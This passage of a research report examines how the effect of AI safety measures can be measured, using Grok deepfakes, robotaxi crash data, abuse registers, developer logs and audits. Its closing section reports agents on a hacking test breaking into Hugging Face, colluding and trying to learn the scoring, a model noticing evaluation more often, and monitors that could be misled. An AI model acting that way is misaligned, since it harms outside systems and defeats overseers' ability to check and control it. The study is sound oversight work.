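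Later observations suggest that the improvement on X lasted. In April, NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* reported dozens of sexualised images of real women posted over the previous month, but apparently far fewer than in January. Researchers who spoke to *WIRED* in June also saw a decline, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Neither outlet took a random sample like those of January, so the size of the lasting fall is unknown, though it seems fairly safe to say it was large. It is also unclear how much of the fall came from the paywall, the block, the regulators' attention or users getting bored.

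### The images nobody could count

Grok also has its own app and website, where images are private unless the user shares them. Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that the restrictions did not cover the app or the website. Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok on 19 January and found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. This finding does not measure the rate of abuse, because xAI allowed sexual images of imaginary adults and the conversations that outsiders can obtain may differ from those that users keep private.

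Outsiders can at least test how the private service responds to requests. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports an experiment in which nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts on 14–16 January and in 29 of 43 on 27–28 January. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused every request when given the same or nearly identical prompts, so refusing was technically feasible.

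The fall from 82% to 67% could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.10), and the reporters did not set out to run the same test twice. But the method is sound and doesn't require the company's permission. A monitor could recruit consenting adults and submit the same list of requests every week to the public account, the app and the website. This would show which service a restriction had reached and when, but not how many people make such requests.

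The safety measure made observation harder. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline for child abuse images, told NBC News that they could not search for criminal material behind Grok's paywall and so did not know what its users were generating. *WIRED* found dozens of explicit images of real women among hundreds of public links on Grok's website, but the site hid the dates, so images from before and after the measure cannot be compared. People shown in private images may never find out, so surveys of victims would miss much of this harm too.

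Displacement from X to the app and website could therefore have cancelled part of the gain. The public data cannot say how much.

### What courts and regulators found

Courts and regulators can demand evidence that outsiders can't. In March 2026 a court in Amsterdam ordered xAI to stop Grok from generating undressing images. According to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch court orders X, Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content*, xAI's lawyers had claimed that strict safeguards had been in place since 20 January, but the court found this hard to reconcile with the evidence. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) describes a demonstration on 9 March in which Grok could still generate such images. One successful attempt can refute a claim that something is impossible, but a monitor also needs to know how often it happens.

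The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada came closest to asking whether the safeguards worked. In June it concluded that the companies had added several layers of safeguards but had not shown that they worked. IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* reports that the measures had cut incidents of sexualised deepfakes by 50%. AI Forensics measured a much larger fall, but the two figures may describe different things, since one refers to incidents and the other to a share of public images. According to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*, xAI refused to suspend the image generator but agreed to send the commissioner quarterly reports and independent audits with evidence that the safeguards work.

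Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, had not reached even a provisional view on X by October. Its investigation cannot cover images created in the standalone Grok service, because of gaps in the law. Ofcom says xAI nevertheless restricted that service in January, so that people could not use it to make images of real people in revealing clothing. The Reuters reporters, some of them in Britain, obtained such images at the end of that month. Their test took few resources and was a useful outside check on a reported safeguard.

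Vergnolle writes that the European Commission's investigation was still open in December. She also found that X's three annual risk reports under EU law never assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The reports therefore provided no baseline for judging the January restrictions.

### Robotaxis and the human benchmark

Robotaxis leave a fuller record, which includes mandatory crash reports and mileage figures as well as insurance claims from people whose cars are hit. Investigators can also use human drivers' crashes on the same kinds of road to estimate what would have happened if people had been driving instead.

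Employees of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, wrote the most detailed comparisons with human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. They reported 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than a human benchmark, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. An earlier study by employees of Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re (Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024) used liability claims over 25.3 million miles. It counted nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, compared with the 78 and 26 expected from human drivers.

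Critics and defenders of these studies argue mostly about the benchmark. Robotaxi companies must report even minor contact, while many human drivers don't call the police after a crash. The federal road safety agency estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so investigators divide the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises the human rate by 47%. The result depends partly on that correction. If robotaxis had 80% fewer injury crashes than the corrected benchmark, they would still have 71% fewer than the uncorrected one.

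Waymo's passenger service kept mostly to city streets in a few places with mild weather, so a national average that includes motorways and icy roads is a poor comparison. Kusano and colleagues instead used human crashes from the same areas and types of road. Which human drivers to include is also debatable. The average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so a robotaxi might beat it without beating a sober driver in a new car. Di Lillo and colleagues partly addressed this by adding a benchmark of recent car models, which reduced the estimated advantage only slightly, to 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury.

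Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with police reports, because the injured party has a reason to file whichever kind of car was at fault. But paid claims measure liability rather than harm, so a pedestrian who caused the crash may be badly hurt and never be counted.

Waymo's authorship of the study is a reason for caution, but a weaker one than it would be for a study of private chat logs, because other researchers can obtain the crash reports and rebuild the benchmark. The 56.7 million miles driven are still too few to show whether Waymo's cars reduce deaths. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so fewer than one would be expected over that distance, and a record without any would prove little.

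These studies compare a whole product with human drivers, so they don't show what any single safety measure contributed. A software recall would let investigators study one measure, since it has a date and the company knows which cars received the update. They could compare the rate, per million miles, of the type of crash the recall was meant to prevent before and after the update. They would still need enough of those crashes for the comparison, and companies usually issue a recall after only a few.

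### Registers that others keep

When neither the product nor the harm is visible in public, investigators may turn to registers that other organisations keep for their own purposes. These organisations exist independently of AI companies, but some rely on the companies for reports.

Hotlines for child abuse images already record AI involvement. *Position*, a paper on preventing AI-generated abuse material (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), cites more than 440,000 AI-related reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the first half of 2025, compared with 7,000 in 2023–2024. It also cites a 400% increase at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) since 2024.

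If the 7,000 covers both years, NCMEC's monthly figure rose about 250-fold. Such a jump suggests a change in who was reporting. NCMEC has since said that Amazon filed the vast majority of the AI-related reports it received for 2025, after finding abuse images in data Amazon had gathered to train AI. Those images were not necessarily AI-generated. One company's precaution of screening its training data therefore looked like a huge increase in harm. To be usable, the register would have to separate AI-generated images from images found in training data, and count each image once however many companies report it.

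Outsiders can survey victims without depending on companies' diligence. Kale and colleagues cite a survey in which 1 in 17 American teenagers said they had been victims of deepfake nudes, and another in which 13% of US victims of sexual extortion said the offender had used AI. But a teenager who was a victim in 2024 will still answer yes to the first survey's question in 2027. To detect the effect of a law or a filter, the survey would have to ask about the past year, in the same words each time. If 2% of teenagers had been victims in that year, each round of the survey would need about 2,300 teenagers to detect a fall to 1%.

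Death statistics are much less informative about AI. Death certificates are coded by mechanism, such as poisoning or hanging, and no standard code records a conversation with a chatbot. About 49,000 people a year die by suicide in the United States. In a typical year, chance alone moves that count by up to about 430 in either direction, so the effect of a chatbot safeguard that saved 200 lives would not stand out.

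Coroners could routinely record which chatbots a person had used and when. In 2022 the coroner at the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old in London, examined what she had seen on social media and concluded that it had contributed to her death. Researchers could compare records of chatbot use with the habits of similar people who had not died. Without that comparison the records would be misleading, since chatbots are so widely used that many people who die will have used one.

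As in the bank example, fraud registers are limited because victims rarely know whether a chatbot wrote the message. Police could take a random sample of cases each year, preserve the messages, and ask AI developers to search their logs for matching text. Any matches would link losses in the register to the chatbot that wrote the message. This would be better than adding a question about AI to the complaint form, which would record victims' suspicions, which grow with news coverage.

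### Tracing an abuse image to the model that made it

Even a hotline with a complete record of AI-generated images can't judge a developer's safeguard, because it doesn't know which model made each image. Suppose one company's model produces 5% of the AI-generated images that reach a hotline, and a new filter stops 80% of that model's images. The total would fall by only 4%, too little to notice amid the increases that hotlines have reported. If analysts could sort the images by model, they would easily see the drop in images from that company's model.

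Developers can attach metadata recording an image's origin and edits, or embed a watermark, a signal in the image itself that software can detect. Kale and colleagues describe both as ways to learn which models are producing abusive material. They are least useful for the modified open models that offenders favour, because retraining can remove a watermark. Kale and colleagues want researchers to find a watermark that cannot be trained away without ruining the model.

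Investigators can also try to recognise the model rather than the image. Some platforms keep digital fingerprints of models known to be built for abuse and block uploads that match. The usual fingerprint matches only exact copies, so a small change to the model defeats it. Other methods compare a suspect model with the one it was derived from, but investigators often don't know which model that was. An image may also be a real photograph partly altered with AI, which makes it hard to tell whether a child is currently being abused, let alone which model was involved.

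Generating child sexual abuse images is illegal in the United States even as a test, so developers either test related but legal content or don't test at all. Hotlines are allowed to hold the images but not to assess what models can produce. Law enforcement is allowed to do both but can lack the money and expertise.

Researchers therefore use harmless stand-ins. Kale and colleagues trained image models on separate pictures of people with blonde hair and people with glasses, and the models could then produce blonde people with glasses, a combination absent from the training data. The result suggests that removing abuse images from training data may not be enough if the model can combine legal pictures of children with legal adult content. It shows what models can do, but does not estimate how much abuse material any filter prevents. Kale and colleagues recommend that lawmakers let vetted institutions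 test for this capability securely. Such an institution could compare models before and after a safeguard, and a hotline that knew the source of its images could then check whether the improvement also held outside testing.

### When outside measurement works

Outsiders had a chance to measure harm from Grok because the images were public, the account name identified the product, and X announced its changes. Each of these conditions can easily change. Once someone saves an image and posts it elsewhere, outsiders can't trace it to Grok unless a watermark survives. A platform can restrict data collection, as CIR found, or move the activity behind a paywall. If a company changes its filters without announcing it, outsiders have to guess the date from the data.

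The date a law takes effect is more useful for a before-and-after comparison than the date of a crisis, because monitors can prepare for it. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect at the start of December 2026, a date legislators had settled months before. During those months, a monitor could have taken a random sample of public images every day, using a fixed definition and classifier and recording each user's status. It could also have sent the same test requests to a dozen services from inside and outside the EU. Companies may comply early, so the baseline should begin well before the law takes effect.

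Outsiders could use this approach to test another change that Ofcom obtained. xAI now prevents people with UK internet addresses from using the standalone Grok service to make or view pornographic images. Testers could submit identical requests from the UK and from a country without the restriction, and repeat them after every update. The results would show whether the block still works, but not how much use it pushed elsewhere.

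## Data that only developers hold

A monitor can send Grok the same test requests every week, but only xAI knows how many people make such requests and how many succeed. Most AI use happens in private conversations, and the company that runs the service usually holds the only full record of them.

### What the records would supply

Each kind of record would fill a different gap in the methods for estimating a safety measure's effect.

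| What the developer holds | What a monitor could do with it |
|---|---|
| Number of users and conversations, by model version, country and age | Supply the exposure in the incident formula, and see whether the mix of users has changed |
| Flagged conversations | Count precursors and near misses |
| Refusals and blocked actions | Estimate the share of attempts that a safeguard blocks |
| Account bans, and new accounts opened by the same people | Estimate how many offenders return |
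| Dates of safeguard changes, and which users received them | Run an interrupted time series, a difference-in-differences comparison or a staggered rollout |
| Users' true ages | Compare people just above and just below an age limit |
| Internal incident records | Estimate the chance that an incident becomes public |

For example, if a company's files contain 200 incidents and public databases contain 10 of them, an incident has about a 5% chance of being reported publicly. This assumes that incidents the company missed are as likely to be reported publicly as those it recorded.

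The dates of safeguard changes are probably the easiest data for developers to release, because a dated list of changes exposes no conversations. Such a list would have shown whether xAI tightened Grok's filters before X announced the block on undressing people in images.

Developers also lack some data about how their models are used. Rao and colleagues note that a developer whose model runs inside another company's product doesn't know how people use the model unless that company monitors use and shares what it learns. If a hospital chatbot gives wrong doses, the logs may belong to the hospital or its supplier, and a monitor would then have to ask them as well as the developer.

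Even complete logs stop when the conversation does, so they can supply exposure, dates and intermediate measures but rarely harm outcomes.

### OpenAI's figures on suicidal conversations

In a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Four months later, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million, 0.15% of which is 1.35 million people. This estimates how many users are in danger, but it doesn't show how many ChatGPT has harmed, because many would have been suicidal anyway and ChatGPT may have helped some.

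The estimate also depends on the software that flags conversations. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly because these conversations are so rare. For example, if 0.05% of users are at risk, and the software flags 90% of them along with 0.1% of everyone else, it would flag 0.145% of all users, and more than two-thirds of those would be false alarms. If an update halved the false alarms, the published share would fall by about a third, to 0.095%, even though the users had not changed.

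OpenAI also claims to have made ChatGPT's replies safer, and offers three comparisons. In real use, the share of replies about suicide and self-harm that didn't fully comply with its guidelines fell by an estimated 65%. Clinicians who rated 630 replies to difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesired replies from the new version of GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, automated grading put the new version's compliance at 91%, up from 77% for the previous version of GPT-5, which means 61% fewer failures.

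The clinicians add some outside judgement, but they belong to a network that OpenAI built, and they agreed with one another on only 71 to 77% of replies. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and how much depends on how many replies they considered bad. If they rejected half, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and an observed agreement of 74% would give a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.48. If they rejected a fifth, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and kappa would be only 0.19.

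OpenAI selected the difficult conversations because models were likely to answer them badly. If it chose some partly because the old model had failed on them, a new model that was no better overall would still score higher, since its mistakes would fall on other conversations. The 65% estimate from real use avoids this problem, but it can't be credited to the new training alone, because OpenAI had also expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks.

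None of these comparisons followed the users, so they show only whether replies matched OpenAI's guidelines, not whether anyone came to less harm.

A later update, from May, is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes the system keeps about signs of danger in earlier conversations, and training that helps ChatGPT recognise danger as it builds up. In long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, performance on safe replies improved by 50%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting level, so readers can't compare this result with the compliance rates from October. The starting level also affects how much unsafe replies fell. A rise in safe replies from 60% to 90% would cut unsafe ones by three-quarters, while a rise from 30% to 45% would cut them by only about a fifth. OpenAI also gave no new estimate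 of the share of users at risk.

### Account bans and misuse reports

On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each six-month period. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024. The number fell to 690,000 in the first half of 2025, rose to 1.45 million in the second half, and reached 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to Anthropic (2026).

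An almost eightfold increase in bans in six months could mean more misuse, more users, better detection or a wider definition. In August 2025, Anthropic described bans for breaking its usage policy, but by January 2026 it had widened the stated definition to include breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries it serves. The January page doesn't break down the bans by reason. One spammer who opens 10,000 accounts may also count as 10,000 bans.

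Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans in the second half of 2025, which is 3.3% of the 52,000 appeals and 0.12% of all bans. These figures don't measure how many bans were mistakes, because most people who lost an account didn't appeal and Anthropic itself decided the appeals.

Its reports of child abuse material to NCMEC, the American clearing house, rose from 613 items in the first half of 2025 to 5,005 in the second. The earlier edition mentions only hash-matching, which recognises known images by their digital fingerprints. The later one adds classifiers, which can also detect new images. As with Amazon's reports, the count can rise because a company searches harder, even if the problem is no worse.

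Misuse reports contain more detail but no rates. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, including some that ran scams and covert influence campaigns. The company's investigators can find evidence that outsiders can't. In one case in its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the people running an influence campaign had asked ChatGPT to edit their internal work reports, which described how they kept the operation secret. Such a case proves that a kind of misuse exists and shows how it works, but not how many similar networks went unnoticed or how many people the campaign deceived.

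One company's logs may also cover only part of an operation. In 2025, OpenAI described a returning campaign, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) mentions a Chinese influence operator who used more than one model. If OpenAI bans such a group, its logs can't show whether the group stopped or continued elsewhere. A neutral body that pooled several developers' records, as carmakers do with some safety data, would have a better chance of finding out.

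According to a summary by goargulaainews.web.app (2026), Anthropic analysed a larger set of cases, 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that 67.3% had used AI to write malware. The share of actors it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Because these figures cover only people who were caught, they don't show whether attackers became more dangerous or Anthropic got better at catching the dangerous ones.

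The companies defined almost all of these measures themselves. The main exception is child abuse material, which the law defines.

| Published figure | Who graded it | Could an outsider repeat it? | Does it reach a harm outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: users with signs of suicidal planning | OpenAI | No | No |
| OpenAI: replies in real use | OpenAI | No | No |
| OpenAI: clinicians' ratings | Clinicians in OpenAI's network | Partly, with new conversations | No |
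| OpenAI: tests from May 2026 | OpenAI | Partly, with new conversations | No |
| OpenAI: misuse reports | OpenAI's investigators | Only where the activity was public | Sometimes, in single cases |
| Anthropic: account bans | Anthropic | No | No |
| Anthropic: child abuse reports | Anthropic, before sending them to NCMEC | NCMEC can check the images | Partly, since the images may record abuse that had nothing to do with AI |

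### Why voluntary figures can mislead

A company that publishes voluntarily can choose which figures to release. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI described "encouraging engagement" with its parental controls but gave no number. Selective release can also mislead readers. Suppose a company tracks ten indicators, and by chance five improve by 10% and five worsen by 10%. If it publishes only the five that improved, readers see a 10% gain although the average did not change, and they cannot easily tell that anything was left out.

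The company can also change its definitions, often for good reasons. OpenAI warned in October 2025 that its tools would develop and that later figures might not be comparable. Switching to a better definition is fine if the company also grades a sample of conversations under both versions.

The hardest problem is that detecting more harm makes a company look worse. Suppose two companies' chatbots each have 1,000 dangerous conversations a month, and one company's software finds 800 of them while the other's finds 200. If both publish their counts, the more careful company appears four times as dangerous. It may attract bad headlines and lawsuits, which gives its managers a reason to spend less on detection. One participant in the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues describe said that some parties have incentives to withhold information that is useful to society but makes them look bad.

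All of this can happen without anyone lying, because an honest company would face the same pressures. Outsiders couldn't easily tell an honest company from a dishonest one.

### Legal access and legal protection

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request non-public data from the largest online platforms and search engines, even if the company has refused to share it. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, and they must study serious risks to society in the EU or the measures companies take against those risks. Studying those measures comes close to studying whether a safety measure works.

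On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to fall under the strictest rules of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported 159 million for ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). The legal basis had been in question because a chatbot composes answers rather than listing links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that the law should cover ChatGPT anyway.

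OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), so it will be some time before researchers can report what data they obtained. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many questions to be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise the service. The important question for a monitor is whether researchers can get data on private conversations about self-harm, which are very different from web searches.

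Most other chatbots remain outside these rules. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the Act, and its figures exclude the rest. Even for ChatGPT, OpenAI can ask the regulator to amend an Article 40 request if it doesn't have the data, or if disclosure would endanger its security or trade secrets. Researchers also can't use Article 40 to make a company randomise a safeguard.

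A separate proposal is for developers to promise not to punish outsiders who test their models in good faith, an arrangement known as a "safe harbour". Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven leading developers and found that none fully protected independent safety research. Under their terms of service, a researcher who tried to get round a filter could be banned or even sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour.

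A safe harbour would make tests like the Reuters reporters' experiment with Grok less risky for the people who run them. These tests provide evidence about how a model behaves, but not about how people use it. A fraudster could claim to be a researcher, so developers might reasonably require people to register their tests in advance. But if the developer alone decides who may register, it can exclude its critics.

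Protection from punishment also doesn't guarantee continued access. Adan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied twelve African projects that evaluated AI. Teams that designed an evaluation without controlling the computing power, funding and model access behind it were at most partially independent. Free credits from a provider count only as partial control, because the provider can withdraw them. A monitor that expects to run the same tests for ten years should therefore pay for its own access, ideally under a law that forbids the developer from cutting it off.

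### Studying records without taking them away

Vetted researchers can study the logs without having their own copy by working in a secure data room, on a computer that the data holder or a trusted third party controls. Staff check every result before it leaves the room. National statistics offices already use this arrangement for tax and health records. It suits questions that require reading conversations, such as whether the software's flags are correct. However, the researchers still see private material, and they can study only the data the company has provided.

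Another approach uses PySyft, software developed by the non-profit OpenMined. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), it lets researchers analyse non-public data without seeing or copying it. For example, a researcher might write a program that counts flagged conversations by month and test it on invented data. The data holder would then approve the program, run it on the real logs and return only the monthly totals.

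Totals can still expose people. If one query counts 20 flagged users in a town and a second, leaving out one resident, counts 19, the researcher knows that this resident was flagged. A method called differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise:

published count = true count + noise, with the noise drawn from a Laplace distribution of scale 1/ε

If each person adds at most one to the count, removing someone's record changes the probability of any published answer by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy but adds more noise. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, and the noise is below 30 in 95% of cases. An error of 30 is trivial in a count of 1.35 million users but makes a count of 20 useless. Each query also reveals a little more, and after 100 such queries the guarantee has weakened to ε = 10, a factor of about 22,000, which protects hardly anyone. A monitor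 therefore has to limit its queries and choose the important ones in advance.

The US government has begun to study such methods. In March 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed to work with OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI while keeping data, models or tests confidential, according to *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (NIST, 2026). The research is meant to inform voluntary standards. The agreement doesn't require any developer to open its logs. If the developer has to approve each query, the researcher is not an independent monitor.

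### Checking that the records are complete

Privacy methods protect users, but if the database is incomplete or badly labelled, a total computed correctly from it will still be wrong. A monitor can check the labels by drawing its own random sample and having its own experts grade it.

Suppose a company's software flags 0.15% of users as suicidal. The monitor's clinicians review 1,000 flagged users and judge 40% of the flags correct. They also review 10,000 unflagged users and find 5 whom the software missed. The corrected share of users at risk is

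0.15% × 0.4 + 99.85% × 0.05% ≈ 0.11%

The software catches about 55% of the real cases. A monitor that knows each company's detection rate can divide its count of correct flags by that rate to estimate the actual number of cases. This removes much of the penalty for companies that look harder and so find more. The two companies that found 800 and 200 dangerous conversations had detection rates of 80% and 20%, so the estimate for each is 1,000.

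The estimate is imprecise because the sample contained only five missed cases. The expected number could plausibly be anywhere from about two to twelve, which would put the share of users at risk between 0.08% and 0.18%. A precise estimate would require reviewing far more than 10,000 unflagged users, most of whom would have no connection to suicide.

A random sample offers no protection if the company deletes embarrassing records before the sample is drawn. To detect this, the monitor can require the company to run each day's records through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint, and to hand over the fingerprint that day. The fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the conversations, but if anyone later deletes a record or changes a single letter, the records will no longer match it.

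The company can also hash records in pairs, then hash the resulting fingerprints in pairs, and repeat until one fingerprint remains. It can then prove that a particular conversation was among a billion that day by showing about 30 fingerprints instead of the whole log. Internet companies already use this structure to keep public records of the certificates that identify websites.

A commitment proves that nobody altered the records afterwards, but not that they were complete to begin with. The monitor can test completeness by holding its own conversations from accounts the company doesn't recognise. If it holds 300 such conversations and all of them appear in the log, it can be 95% confident that less than 1% of comparable conversations are missing.

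### The developers' objections

Developers have serious reasons not to share their logs. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and even with names removed, times and other details can identify someone. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, companies may not legally share personal data in activity logs without consent, and promises to business customers can also prevent sharing.

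Privacy is a strong objection to letting outsiders read conversations, but a weak one to publishing totals or the dates of safeguard changes. For queries about large groups, adding noise to the results addresses the objection. When experts have to read conversations, using a data room and a small random sample limits the intrusion but doesn't eliminate it. Asking users for permission would respect their privacy better, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse, especially if those who refuse have something to hide.

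Trade secrets are a narrower concern. A competitor could use detailed usage data to see which products are growing, or use a description of a filter to copy it. Vetted access and confidentiality rules address most of this risk. OpenAI voluntarily announces its total number of users, so that figure is unlikely to be a vital secret.

Attackers could use a list of refusals to find gaps in a filter, so a monitor may have to delay publishing some details or withhold them. A second copy of the logs would also give thieves another target. Data rooms and remote queries are safer than sending data to a university because they don't create that copy.

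A company facing lawsuits may fear that any estimate of harm will become evidence against it, and privacy technology does not remove that risk. A California court has combined several mental-health cases against OpenAI into one proceeding, and plaintiffs' lawyers have announced more. Legislators could bar plaintiffs from using the monitor's findings but still let them demand the company's own records. That might encourage companies to keep better records, but it would also deny injured people the evidence that is hardest for them to produce. Requiring every developer to report would at least keep those that disclose voluntarily from being the only targets.

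### When nobody holds the data

All these remedies depend on someone having the logs. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can run it on their own computer. The developer receives no record of that use, so the law can't compel it to produce one. A participant in one of the NIST workshops called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

Websites that distribute models can count downloads, but downloads are a poor measure of exposure because an automated system may download the same model a thousand times for one user, and an app with a million users may need only one download. Companies that run open models for customers have logs that a monitor could ask for, but these logs would not cover people who avoid scrutiny by running models on their own machines.

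A downloaded open model doesn't change without notice, so researchers can repeat a test on it years later, with or without a safeguard. This lets them measure the second link in the chain, model behaviour, better than they can for a commercial chatbot. They can see very little of the third link, what people do with the model, though surveys and public traces, such as the images that reach hotlines, can reveal some of it.

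The gap also affects studies of commercial systems. If a new filter drives fraudsters from a commercial chatbot to an open model, no developer's log will show where they went.

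## Audits and assessments inside AI companies

Usage logs record what people and models did, but not whether a company's safety measures work as claimed. To check that, outsiders can read the company's published safety policy, test its models through an interface, or work inside the company with employee-level access.

### Reading the published policy

After the 2024 government summit on AI in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and controls risks, and how it governs the whole process.

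For each company and criterion, the raters gave a percentage score, quoted the relevant passage, explained their reasoning and suggested an improvement. They weighted the 780 judgements and combined them into an overall score for each company. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from lacking commitments that at least one competitor has already made.

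No company scored 25% or more for stating how much risk it would accept. Most use phrases such as "as appropriate" to describe major decisions such as pausing development, so readers can't tell afterwards whether the company did what it promised.

Anthropic's score of 34% reflects its written commitments, not the share of necessary precautions it takes. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, and they acknowledge that practice may differ. They also checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. Companies have a reason to write down less than they do in practice, because California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework. This makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one, so a company's score could fall because of legal caution even if its safety practices stayed the same.

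Reviewers sometimes see more than the public documents. In May 2026, for example, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of one section of Anthropic's risk report. But the Frontier Model Forum points out that documents describe how a safeguard is meant to work, and it may perform differently under stress.

### Testing a model through an interface

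In most outside evaluations, a developer lets evaluators send questions and tasks to a model shortly before release. The evaluators can repeat the developer's tests, which may expose scoring errors, or use their own methods to look for failures the developer didn't think of.

Outside evaluators often have to hurry. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra in five business days and got four. A voluntary standard used by several evaluators says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time it had. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power".

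Even with more time, an evaluator who sees only the finished model could miss signs of scheming that the model showed midway through training and hid by the end. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) give this warning in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. They also cite research in which OpenAI's o3 mentioned being evaluated in 2% of cases early in one phase of training and in over 20% later.

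Outsiders who test models only through an interface also learn little about how the developer uses its own models. Developers now let AI agents write code, run experiments and help train other models, often with fewer restrictions than the public versions have. The danger depends on which systems those agents can reach and whether anyone would notice if they misbehaved. Outsiders can hardly judge either without access inside the company.

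### Three assessments from the inside

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems, at Anthropic in March 2026. It assessed the software that monitors Anthropic's own agents and flags suspicious behaviour.

The second followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated with Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, and published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). During the same weeks, the two organisations tested OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, as CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported in October.

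| | Anthropic's monitoring | Hugging Face incident | OpenAI's monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | One from METR | Two from METR, one from Redwood | One from METR, one from Redwood |
| Time | Three weeks in March 2026 | Six days on site between 29 July and 16 August 2026 | 21 July to 11 August 2026 |
| Access | Part of the live monitoring system | About 1,300 agent transcripts, the agents' messages to one another, nine researchers | Internal code, documents and some technical staff |
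| Main limits | No reported test of how staff handled alerts | Could not query the main model involved; safeguards were out of scope | Assessors had not verified the fixes |
| What the public got | A report with redactions | A detailed report that OpenAI could redact | A broad summary of a 61-page report |

At Anthropic, the assessor found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. The monitoring missed some of the agents' activity, and it could be misled about activity it did see. Anthropic fixed one of the bugs within 24 hours. METR described another flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence that access to the real system matters. However, the assessment was a one-off, and METR's public report describes no procedure in case Anthropic refused to fix the problems.

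In the Hugging Face investigation, METR tried to explain the agents' behaviour. It concluded that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test was scored. METR couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI said it had locked away from its own researchers too. METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

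For their assessment, OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions covering the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. The agreed scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies work, so the most detailed embedded assessment so far provides no direct evidence about whether a safety measure is effective.

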